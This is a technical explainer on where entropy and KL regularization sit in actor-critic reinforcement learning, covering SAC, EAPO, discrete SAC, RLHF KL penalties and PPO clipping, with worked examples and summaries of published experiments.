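An entropy bonus is a KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy, plus a constant $\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|$ for every decision. The constant makes no difference in the actor's loss because it has no gradient. It also makes no difference in the critic if every episode has the same number of decisions and every decision has the same number of actions, since all policies then collect the same total. It does matter in the critic when actions affect how long the episode lasts.

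Route B has one more decision than route A, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the constant for that decision is 0.139, more than the plain margin of 0.1. If the critic includes a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, the uniform policy in the second state incurs no penalty. The soft value there is then 0.9, and the actor goes back to taking route A with probability 0.731. This matches the result with the actor-only bonus, but only because the policy in the second state is uniform. If the four actions had different rewards, the policy would favor the better ones, and the penalty for doing so would count against route B.

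This calculation helps explain why the DQN variant with an entropy bonus did better on Atari than the one with a KL penalty. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel used the same exploration method in all conditions and changed only the line of code that computes the target. They report that the constant "made a big difference" at $\tau = 0.1$. In a game with six actions, the constant would be $0.1\ln 6 = 0.18$ per decision. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that survives indefinitely would collect a discounted total of 18 from it, which is large in a game where the agent scores a point only every few dozen decisions. The experiment had only two runs per game, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction should also depend on the game, because in some games staying alive longer only wastes time.

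### One training step

The version of SAC that most people now use comes from a follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). This version trains an actor, two critics and the temperature, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic for computing targets.

1. The agent samples an action from the actor and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
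2. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer. For each next state $s'$ it samples a new action $a'$ from the current actor and computes the target
$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a') - \tau\log\pi(a'|s')\Big],$$
where $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$ are the slow copies. If the episode ended with this step, the target is just $r$.
3. Both critics reduce their squared error against $y$.
4. For each state in the batch, the actor generates an action $u$ and adjusts its parameters to lower $\tau\log\pi(u|s) - \min_i Q_i(s,u)$.
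5. The temperature moves to bring the policy's entropy closer to a chosen target.
6. The slow copies move a small fraction of the way toward the trained critics.

SAC was designed for continuous actions, but the target works the same way in the two-route task. After route B, the reward is 0 and the next action $a'$ has probability 1/4 and value 0.9, so the target is $0 + 0.9 - 0.1\ln(1/4) = 1.039$. Because $a'$ comes from the current actor, the target describes the current policy even if the stored experience is old, so SAC can reuse data that PPO would have to throw away.

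SAC takes the minimum over two critics to counter overestimation. An actor that follows a critic's predictions tends to find actions whose values the critic has overestimated, and the targets then pass the error on to earlier states. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a humanoid task with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but two critics made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

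SAC also updates its actor by differentiating through the critic, whereas A3C and PPO treat the advantage as a fixed number. In SAC, the action is a differentiable function of the state and some random noise, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would affect the critic's prediction and pass that gradient back to the actor's parameters.

### Tuning the temperature moves the objective

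In the original SAC, the temperature was effectively the scale of the rewards, and choosing it badly could ruin performance. The right value depends on how large the rewards are, which varies between tasks and also changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore restated the problem as maximizing plain return subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar H$. The average lets the policy be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. The temperature becomes the multiplier that enforces this constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it by lowering

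$$L(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\tau\log\pi(a|s) - \tau\bar H\big].$$

The derivative with respect to $\tau$ is the policy's average entropy minus the target. The temperature therefore falls when average entropy is above the target and rises when it is below.

A common target entropy, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is minus the number of action dimensions. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on its density and has no lower limit. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1. If each action dimension runs from −1 to 1, the target is equivalent to choosing uniformly from about 18% of each dimension's range.

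When the entropy is negative, the entropy term makes long episodes less attractive rather than more. For a robot with eight action dimensions and a policy exactly at the target entropy, the term averages $-8\tau$ per step. The sign also depends on the units of the actions. Multiplying the action values by ten adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the entropy for each dimension without changing the agent's behavior.

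The temperature appears in the critic's target, so adjusting it changes what the critic is trained to predict. The algorithm recomputes the entropy term of each target with the current actor and temperature instead of storing it in the replay buffer, but the critics take time to fit the new targets. Adjusting the temperature can also change which policy is best. In the two-route task, the average entropy over the states visited is 0.84 at $\tau = 0.05$ and 0.94 at $\tau = 0.1$. Raising the entropy target from 0.84 to 0.94 would change the actor's more likely route from A to B.

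This happens even though the constrained problem is to maximize plain return, because the practical algorithm simplifies the exact solution. The exact solution has a separate temperature for each time step, which Haarnoja and colleagues derive by working backward from the end of the episode. They then drop the dependence on time to get the practical algorithm. In the second state of the two-route task, a uniform policy loses no reward and meets any entropy target below $\ln 4$. The exact temperature for that step would therefore be zero, and route B would get no credit for the entropy there. With a single temperature for all steps, route B gets full credit for it.

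In their benchmark, with five random seeds per task, automatic tuning worked well on every task, while the comparison version of SAC needed a temperature tuned separately for each one. This is good evidence that automatic tuning saves work, but it does not establish that the final policy is the solution to the exact constrained problem.

### What a SAC critic's prediction contains

A SAC critic's output includes entropy as well as reward, so reading it as expected return can be badly misleading. At the start of the two-route task, the soft value at $\tau = 0.1$ is 1.090, although no policy can collect more than 1.0. Task reward contributes 0.940, the entropy of the first choice 0.067 and the expected entropy of the second 0.083. The entropy part can be much larger in longer tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\tau = 0.1$ and a steady entropy of 1 in every state, it comes to 10. When SAC tunes the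 temperature, the critic's predictions can rise or fall because $\tau$ has changed, even if the agent is collecting the same rewards. The targets also use the lower of two estimates, so they may be too low even as predictions of reward plus entropy.

The single number can't be split afterward, but the critic can learn the parts separately. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) do this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Many rewards are sums of components. In a simulated moon landing, for example, there are rewards for touching down and penalties for crashing and for using fuel. Expected sums are additive, so a critic with one output per component can recover the total action value by adding the outputs. Their algorithm, SAC-D, treats entropy as one more component. For the start state of the two-route task at $\tau = 0.1$, the outputs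 would be:

| Action | Task reward | Later entropy | Soft action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Route B | 0.900 | 0.139 | 1.039 | 0.595 |

The table shows that entropy causes the preference for route B. The size of a component alone would not establish this, because an entropy value of 10 for both routes would have left the choice unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore propose a measure called influence, which compares the direction in which the critic pushes the action when a given component is included and when it is left out. A large component that is nearly the same for all actions has little influence.

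Learning several values is harder than learning one, and a simple implementation of SAC-D did significantly worse than SAC across eight continuous-control environments. This was partly because it took the lower of the two critics' estimates separately for each component, which made the total too low. The corrected version uses all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. A second change handles conflicts between the components' gradients. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its scores varied more. The decomposition can therefore show how much of the predicted value comes from entropy, with little loss in performance and without changing the objective.

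### Separate critics for reward and entropy

Entropy Advantage Policy Optimization, or EAPO, also learns the two parts separately, but uses the separation to change the objective. Choe and Kim (2025) describe it in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*. An entropy critic $V_H$ learns to predict the discounted sum of $-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$, just as an ordinary critic predicts the discounted sum of rewards. Its one-step error is

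$$\delta^H_t = -\log\pi(a_t|s_t) + \gamma_H V_H(s_{t+1}) - V_H(s_t),$$

and generalized advantage estimation turns these errors into an entropy advantage $\hat A^H_t$. The actor then trains on $\hat A_t + \tau\hat A^H_t$ in place of the usual advantage, without a separate entropy bonus.

The entropy has its own discount, $\gamma_H$, which controls how far ahead entropy counts. If $\gamma_H$ is zero, only the current state's entropy counts, and the first update on a fresh batch is on average the same as with an ordinary bonus in the actor's loss. If $\gamma_H$ equals the task's discount, the objective is the same as SAC's. Values in between give partial credit for later entropy. In the two-route task at $\tau = 0.1$, route B becomes the preferred route when $\gamma_H$ exceeds 0.72. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, Choe and Kim's best setting was 0.8,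 which limits the entropy credit to roughly the next five steps.

They shortened the horizon for a practical reason. *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tests agents on a small grid whose shortest path takes ten steps. PPO with entropy simply added to the reward acted almost deterministically at a low temperature and wandered indefinitely at a high one, even though the temperatures ranged only from 0.002 to 0.004. EAPO came close to the best stochastic policy and was less sensitive to the temperature.

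On Procgen, the agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on 100 new ones. With ten seeds per game, EAPO built on PPO had a mean normalized test score of 0.54 ± 0.06 (95% interval), compared with 0.42 ± 0.07 for PPO with the better of two entropy coefficients. The largest relative gain was in Plunder, where the score rose from 4.16 to 9.0. A shorter entropy horizon helped most in games where an agent can move around without earning any reward. A version of SAC for discrete actions, which has no separate entropy discount, averaged 0.11 and did reasonably well only in games where surviving longer brings a higher score.

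The comparison with PPO is somewhat biased toward EAPO. Choe and Kim chose hyperparameters using three of the sixteen games, including BigFish and Dodgeball, where EAPO's test scores were 55% and 60% higher than PPO's. EAPO also has more hyperparameters to adjust. Still, the gain in Plunder is hard to attribute to this tuning, because Plunder was not one of the three games.

The gains were smaller on four simulated-robot tasks with discretized actions. Choe and Kim added EAPO to both PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which limits each policy change with an explicit constraint on KL divergence. With $\gamma_H$ and the corresponding $\lambda_H$ adjusted for each task, EAPO matched or beat the usual versions of both algorithms, but Choe and Kim describe the improvement as relatively modest. In a maze where the agent has to find a key and open a door, EAPO succeeded with all ten seeds and PPO with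 three. However, both methods were very sensitive to their shared hyperparameters, and in the 2024 version Choe and Kim call the evidence for better exploration inconclusive.

### The same choice in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward often comes from a second model trained on human preferences. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training needs regularization. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. This reference replaces the uniform policy used in entropy regularization.

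One option is to put the penalty in the reward for each token,

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \tau\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $r_t$ is usually zero until the response ends. (Papers on language models tend to write $\beta$ for $\tau$.) The critic's target is built from these modified rewards, so the critic learns to predict the final score minus the expected cost of all later departures from the reference model. The other option is to subtract $\tau$ times the KL divergence in the actor's loss. The critic then predicts the score alone, and a token gets no blame for leading to text where the policy will depart further from the reference.

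For example, suppose the reference model gives the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A ends the response with a score of 1.0. B is followed by one more token. One choice for that token scores 1.3, but the reference model gives it a probability of only 0.01, and all the others score 0. At $\tau = 0.1$, the trained policy almost always picks the 1.3 token after B with either form of the penalty, which incurs a KL penalty of about $0.1\ln 100 = 0.46$.

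| Place of the KL penalty | Critic's prediction after B | Probability of B | Expected score | Score minus total KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token reward | 0.840 | 0.167 | 1.050 | 0.949 |
| Actor's loss | 1.300 | 0.952 | 1.285 | 0.797 |

Putting the penalty in the reward gives a better trade-off between score and divergence over the whole response. Putting it in the loss gives a higher score but allows more drift from the reference model, so the same coefficient does not limit total drift equally. The critic's predictions also mean different things. When the penalty is in the reward, they can fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, even while scores are rising.

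## Does putting entropy in the critic help or harm the task?

In most direct experimental comparisons, an agent with entropy only in the actor's loss collects at least as much task reward as one that also has entropy in the critic, and sometimes much more. Critic entropy harms the task most when actions affect how long an episode lasts, when the temperature changes during training, or when the task needs very precise actions. The main theoretical argument for critic entropy is that it makes policies robust to changes in the task.

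Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, compared the two arrangements on about 30 continuous-control tasks. They call the entropy term in the actor's loss the "entropy cost" and the one in the critic's target the "entropy reward". Yu and colleagues tested SAC against two variants:

- SACLite removes entropy from the critic's target and keeps everything else. In the tabular case its fixed point is the same as with an actor-only bonus.
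- SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so the average bonus per step is close to zero.

### Reward inflation

A critic assigns zero value after an episode ends, so a positive entropy bonus on every earlier step gives the agent a reason to continue rather than stop. Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation, and they use the same term when negative entropy gives the agent a reason to stop too early.

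Their simplest example is SIMPLECHAIN, a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. Each step costs 0.05 until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or more move the agent right. A uniform policy over this range has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so at $\tau = 0.2$ the agent's net reward per step is about

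$$0.2\ln 2 - 0.05 \approx 0.14 - 0.05 = 0.09.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, collecting this indefinitely is worth about 9, while walking straight to the end loses at most 0.2 in task reward. The critic therefore assigns a higher value to never finishing. Episodes stop after 50 steps, but the critic still counts the rewards that would have followed. A uniform policy moves right one time in ten, so it would reach the end within 50 steps in fewer than 1% of episodes.

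Yu and colleagues trained each method with nine random seeds. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC made almost no progress, and its predicted values kept rising as it failed. SACLite and SACZero both learned the task with the same settings. With an adjustable temperature, SAC eventually succeeded in every episode but took longer than SACLite and SACZero. The incentive to avoid ending the episode only disappears once $\tau$ times the entropy falls below 0.05, and until then more training makes the problem worse.

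The same thing happened in BipedalWalker, a more realistic task in which a two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. A fall also ends the episode. After about a million steps of training with SAC, the robot began doing the splits. It stayed on the ground without moving forward, and most episodes ran to the limit of 1,600 steps. It earned no reward for progress, but it avoided the penalty for falling and collected an entropy bonus at every step.

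The entropy bonus shrank at about 1.2 million steps as the temperature fell. At 2 million steps the bonus was very small, but the robot was still doing the splits. SAC's final performance after 5 million steps was clearly worse than SACZero's. Automatic tuning eventually makes the temperature small, so SAC's final objective is close to plain return. But by then the policy may be stuck in a local optimum, and with a small temperature the agent no longer explores enough to leave it.

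SACLite did well on both the standard task and a harder version with pits, stairs and other obstacles. It beat SACZero on the harder version, so removing the average bonus did not remove all of the harm.

### Why the harm continues in tasks that do not end

If a task has no end, adding the same bonus $c$ to every step raises every action value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. The differences between them stay the same, so the best policy doesn't change. Yu and colleagues checked this with a version of SIMPLECHAIN in which the agent can stay at the right end. All three methods learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the maximum.

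However, SAC did much worse than SACLite on two of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, even though these tasks have no natural end either. Depending on the task, the arm has to reach a position, push a box, slide a puck or pick up an object, and it gets a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first is that the average bonus changes during training. They started with a temperature of 1, where a uniform policy earns 0.69 per step for each action dimension. At their discount of 0.98, this adds about 34 to the predicted value for each dimension, or about 136 for the arm's four dimensions. Task rewards, which they normalized and clipped to between −1 and 1, can add up to at most 50 in either direction. As the temperature falls and the policy becomes more precise, the critic has to remove most of the value that the bonus added. If it does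 this faster for some states and actions than for others, the differences between its predictions, which the actor learns from, are temporarily wrong.

The second explanation is that entropy varies between states, so even a bonus that averages zero favors some states over others. This happened in the two-route task, where route B led to a state with more entropy.

SACZero helps separate the two explanations because it removes the changing average but keeps the differences between states. In the pushing task it did about as well as SACLite, which suggests that the changing average was the main problem. In the sliding task it did clearly worse than SACLite, which suggests that the differences between states were harmful there. When the robot had to pick up an object, SACLite did best, followed by SACZero and then SAC, so both problems probably contributed. SACZero also came closer to SACLite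 when training started with a temperature of 0.1, as one would expect if the entropy reward was hiding the task reward.

The results on other tasks were mixed:

| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Four MuJoCo locomotion tasks | Little difference, although SACZero beat SAC on HalfCheetah |
| Eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite | SACLite much better than SAC on three and about equal on five; SACZero no better than SAC |
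| Six navigation tasks with safety constraints | SAC learned more slowly on four; on the other two it struggled to reach the goal and still violated the limit at the end |

Haarnoja and colleagues used the locomotion tasks to evaluate SAC, and Yu and colleagues trained on them with the original hyperparameters. Someone who tested critic entropy only on these tasks would conclude that it makes no difference.

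Yu and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and a starting temperature of 1 magnifies any problem with the entropy reward. Starting at 0.1 helped SAC on BipedalWalker and on a lunar-landing task. But it did not help SAC on the pushing task, and it hurt SACLite on the harder version of BipedalWalker, apparently because the agent explored too little. A high initial temperature increases exploration, but in SAC it also inflates the critic's targets, which SACLite avoids.

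### Discrete actions and a changing temperature

The effect is larger in Atari games, where the agent chooses from a list of up to 18 actions. A discrete version of SAC, which Christodoulou proposed in 2019, performs poorly on many of them. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, trace most of the problem to the critic. They give the two uses of entropy separate coefficients, $\tau$ for the actor and $\zeta$ for the critic. The critic's target is then

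$$y = r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \zeta\log\pi(a'|s')\big],$$

while the actor still maximizes $Q + \tau H$. Standard discrete SAC has $\zeta = \tau$, and setting $\zeta = 0$ gives the discrete counterpart of SACLite.

Asad and colleagues trained both versions on 20 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five seeds per game. To compare algorithms across the Atari games, they scaled scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, then averaged the middle half of the results from all games and seeds. Removing critic entropy improved performance substantially. It also helped on 20 games for other consoles, which have between 18 and 468 actions.

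| Algorithm | Actor entropy | Critic entropy | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete SAC | Automatically tuned | Constant chosen for each game | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.07) |
| Discrete SAC | Automatically tuned | None | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| Discrete SAC | None | None | −0.01 (−0.01 to 0.00) |
| DQN | No actor | None | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.81) |

Removing entropy from the actor as well left the agent no better than random play. This algorithm therefore needs entropy in the actor's loss, at least without some other restraint on the policy. Asad and colleagues also tested updates that penalize the policy for moving far from its previous version. The best of these scored 1.12 without entropy in the actor or the critic, using ten gradient steps per update instead of one.

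A small amount of critic entropy may help slightly when $\zeta$ is held constant and chosen separately for each game, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The best values of $\zeta$ were most often 0.01 and 0.001. Some of the apparent gain could come from choosing the best of four settings for each game.

The default version's failure seems to depend on combining critic entropy with automatic temperature tuning. In a closer study of four games, Asad and colleagues found that discrete SAC did well with or without critic entropy when they used a fixed temperature tuned for each game. With automatic tuning and $\zeta = \tau$, it failed on Alien and BeamRider, and the policy's entropy collapsed in both. Changing the temperature more slowly improved the results. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' first explanation, since every change in temperature also changes the critic's targets.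 Setting $\zeta = 0$ lets the algorithm tune the actor's temperature without changing those targets.

Earlier researchers had blamed other parts of discrete SAC, including its fixed entropy target and its use of the lower of two critics' estimates. Asad and colleagues' version with $\zeta = 0$ kept the fixed entropy target and still scored higher than a method with an adaptive target, which reached 0.72. Using the lower of two estimates did not hurt their version either.

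These results also weaken the argument that agents need critic entropy for exploration. On ten Atari games known to be hard to explore, discrete SAC without critic entropy scored 0.70, compared with 0.47 for DQN and 0.32 for PPO. The actor's entropy was apparently enough for useful exploration. However, neither baseline had entropy in its critic, so the comparison does not measure what critic entropy would have added.

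### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Asad and colleagues prove that actor-critic training can converge when the two coefficients differ. The theorem covers the tabular case with rewards between 0 and 1. In each of $K$ iterations, the critic applies its Bellman backup $m$ times and the actor takes a regularized step that keeps it near its previous policy. The guarantee is for a mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ policies at random and follows it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its soft value is within

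$$\frac{1}{K(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{\gamma^m}{K(1-\gamma)^5} + \frac{|\tau-\zeta|\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

of the best possible soft value. The first two terms go to zero with more iterations. The third is zero when $\zeta = \tau$, but at $\zeta = 0$ it becomes a permanent error proportional to $\tau$.

That permanent error is very large at ordinary settings. With $\tau = 0.01$, 18 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the exact version of the third term, which includes a factor of 2, is about 58,000. No policy can have a soft value above 103 in such a task, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The proof also requires small, shrinking actor steps. The version of discrete SAC that did well on Atari corresponds to the limit of infinitely large steps, so the theorem does not cover it.

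Even a tight bound would not settle whether removing critic entropy helps the task, because the theorem measures the distance from the best soft value, and a policy with a lower soft value can collect more task reward. In the two-route task at $\tau = 0.1$, the actor-only policy has a soft value of 1.069, 0.022 below the best possible, but its plain return of 0.973 is 0.033 higher than that of the policy with the best soft value.

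### Tasks that need precise actions

Putting entropy in the critic lowers the value of states where only a narrow range of actions works, because the policy has to give up entropy there. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that this explains why SAC fails on some control problems that PPO can solve.

In their toy example, the agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every choice earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then choose a number near 0.

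With continuous actions, the soft value of a state under the best soft policy is $\tau\log\int e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}\,da$. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The good interval has a width of 0.2, and the −20 outcomes contribute almost nothing to the integral, so the soft action values of the first choice are

$$\text{good state: } 0.99\,\ln(0.2\,e^{1}) \approx -0.603,$$

$$\text{bad state: } 0.99\,\ln(2\,e^{-1}) \approx -0.304.$$

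The critic therefore gives a higher value to the choice that always leads to a loss. An unrestricted soft policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC's actor is limited to a squashed Gaussian, and in the experiment it settled in the middle of the wrong half, so almost every episode ended in the bad state. PPO learned to go to the good state.

An actor-only bonus at the same temperature would avoid most of this error. The policy in the good state would still choose the narrow interval almost every time, so a plain critic would value the two first choices at 0.99 and −0.99, and the actor would go to the good state with probability 0.88. Full SAC also avoids the problem in this example if the temperature is below $2/\ln 10 \approx 0.87$, but Zhang and colleagues show that suitable rewards can produce the same reversal at any positive temperature.

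They also prove that one can add states to any task with continuous actions so that the best plain policy stays the same, but the best soft policy at a chosen state follows any desired distribution. If one does this at every state, the best soft policy can have the same return as the worst policy in the original task. The construction works because the designer can choose both the rewards and the width of the good intervals in the new states. It proves that there is no general limit on the harm, but it does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

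Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a vehicle along a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor by controlling each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and controlling the one-legged robot Hopper. SAC could fly the quadrotor with simplified dynamics but failed with realistic ones.

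SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of putting entropy in the critic. The PPO agents also had no entropy bonus at all. An ordinary bonus in the actor's loss might have been enough to keep PPO exploring when it got stuck in front of the wall.

SAC-AdaEnt, a modified version of SAC, provides better evidence. It trains a plain critic alongside the soft one. For each state in a batch, it samples several actions and compares the two critics' predictions. If they differ too much, the actor uses the plain critic's values for that state but keeps the entropy term in its own loss, as in SACLite. Otherwise, it uses the soft critic's values, as in SAC.

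| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, $\tau = 0.2$ | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

These are mean returns with standard deviations, and higher is better. The improvement on the quadrotor task is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain on the vehicle task is less certain because the runs vary so much. Automatic temperature tuning improved results on the vehicle task but worsened them on the quadrotor task. It applies one temperature to all states, whereas these tasks need precision at a few critical moments and allow more randomness elsewhere.

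Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual states. In one, the vehicle was about to leave its path, and only a small range of steering and braking would bring it back. A plain critic trained on SAC's own data gave that range the highest value, while the soft critic favored an action that took the vehicle further away. The data was therefore enough to find the right action, and the error came from the entropy in the soft critic's target. In Hopper, a similar distortion seemed to help. The soft critic favored a risky forward lean that had a lower plain value at that stage of training, and the robot later learned to get higher rewards from it.

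### The robustness argument

Avoiding states that need precise actions can be sensible if the agent's actions will be less precise after deployment than during training. Suppose a faulty motor adds a random error of up to 0.2 in either direction to the second choice in the toy example. Even with perfect aim, the agent would hit the narrow interval only half the time, for an average reward of −9.5, so going to the bad state and losing 1 would be much better.

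Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, make this idea precise. They prove that policies trained to maximize reward plus entropy are robust to certain changes in the reward and in the environment's dynamics. The idea is easiest to see for a single decision with a finite number of actions, where

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \tau H[\pi] = \min_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r - \tau\Delta(a)\big] + \tau\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}\Big\}.$$

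On the right, an adversary subtracts $\tau\Delta(a)$ from the reward for each action, and the last term penalizes the adversary to stop it from lowering all rewards without limit. The adversary's best choice is $\Delta(a) = \log\pi(a)$, plus any constant. This reduces the reward most for the actions the policy takes most often, so a policy that relies on one action is hurt the most. Maximizing reward plus entropy is therefore the same as optimizing for the worst change of this kind.

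For changes in the dynamics, the derivation applies the same idea to the action and next state together. The resulting objective uses the logarithm of the reward and includes the entropy of the next state, neither of which is in SAC's usual target. The guarantee for dynamics therefore does not directly apply to the objective normally used to train SAC.

The proof also doesn't settle whether a policy needs critic entropy to be robust. Yu and colleagues tested this with a navigation task similar to Eysenbach and Levine's. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 square from one corner to the opposite one, earning reward as it gets closer to the goal and losing 1 each time it enters either of two penalty zones. The best possible return is about 10.3. After training, Yu and colleagues added an L-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46.

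They also evaluated both methods with the adversarial reward $r - \tau\log\pi(a|s)$ at $\tau = 0.1$. SACLite again performed well, although its critic was trained without entropy. One possible reason is that such a critic still predicts the return of a randomized policy. If a small random error in a later action would greatly reduce the return, the prediction already includes that loss, so the actor learns to avoid the situation even though it gets no reward for future entropy.

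The difference of 0.22 in the navigation test is too small to show that SACLite is more robust, especially since Yu and colleagues report no uncertainty for it and tested only one obstacle. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The test does show that a policy can cope with an unexpected obstacle without entropy in the critic, but SAC could still do better under a larger change in the dynamics or in a task with less room for error.

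## What does PPO's clipping do to the objective?

Clipping removes some samples from the actor's update once the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. It doesn't affect the first gradient step on each batch, so with exact expectations it doesn't change the fixed points of unclipped training. The distortions come from reusing the batch, which makes the surrogate objective depend on how noisy the advantages are and lets the probability of rare actions increase less than that of common ones. In language models, it can also make the policy less random even when the rewards contain no information.

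### Which samples keep a gradient

PPO takes many steps on each batch because new data is often slow or expensive to collect, but the batch becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives where the error comes from. The exact change in return from the old policy to a new one is

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

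where the expectation covers the states and actions that the new policy encounters. The batch contains the states that the old policy visited. Multiplying each advantage by the probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the new action probabilities but not for the new states, so the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ is a good guide near the old policy and can be a bad one further away.

PPO's answer is to stop rewarding movement past a limit. For one sample, the clipped surrogate is

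$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big) = \begin{cases}\hat A\,\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A > 0,\\ \hat A\,\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A < 0.\end{cases}$$

A positive advantage has an upper limit on the ratio and no lower one, and a negative advantage has a lower limit and no upper one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and advantages of $+2$ or $-2$, the four cases outside the clip range are:

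| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho\hat A$ | Clipped version | Surrogate (the smaller) | Slope in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | +2 |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2 |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

A sample loses its gradient only if the policy has already moved $\rho$ more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. If $\rho$ has moved the wrong way, as in the two middle rows, the sample keeps its full gradient, so the update can correct the mistake. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) write this as one condition: a sample contributes if $|\rho-1|\le\epsilon$ or $(\rho-1)\hat A\le 0$.

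Schulman and colleagues call the clipped surrogate a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one because it can never exceed it. But the unclipped surrogate only approximates the return, so a higher clipped surrogate does not guarantee a higher return.

Every probability ratio starts at 1, so if an algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect and the update is exactly that of an ordinary policy gradient.

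Clipping has no effect at a fixed point of the plain update in the tabular case, provided the batch is large enough to remove sampling noise. The clipped surrogate is then a concave function of the new action probabilities, so any local maximum is global. If the plain update is zero at the old policy, that policy already maximizes its own surrogate. Training therefore leaves the policy unchanged, the ratios stay at 1 and the clip never applies. This argument fails with finite batches, because random errors in the advantages move the ratios even when the true advantages are zero.

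### Noisy advantages change the surrogate

The same action in the same state can lead to different sampled advantages, because later actions and the environment vary. The average of the unclipped surrogate depends only on the mean advantage, but clipping affects positive and negative advantages differently, so the average of the clipped surrogate also depends on their spread.

Let $X$ be the sampled advantage of one action, with $X^+ = \max(X,0)$ and $X^- = \max(-X,0)$. The slope of the expected surrogate in that action's ratio is

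$$\begin{aligned}\rho<1-\epsilon:&\quad \mathbb{E}[X^+]\\ 1-\epsilon<\rho<1+\epsilon:&\quad \mathbb{E}[X]\\ \rho>1+\epsilon:&\quad -\mathbb{E}[X^-].\end{aligned}$$

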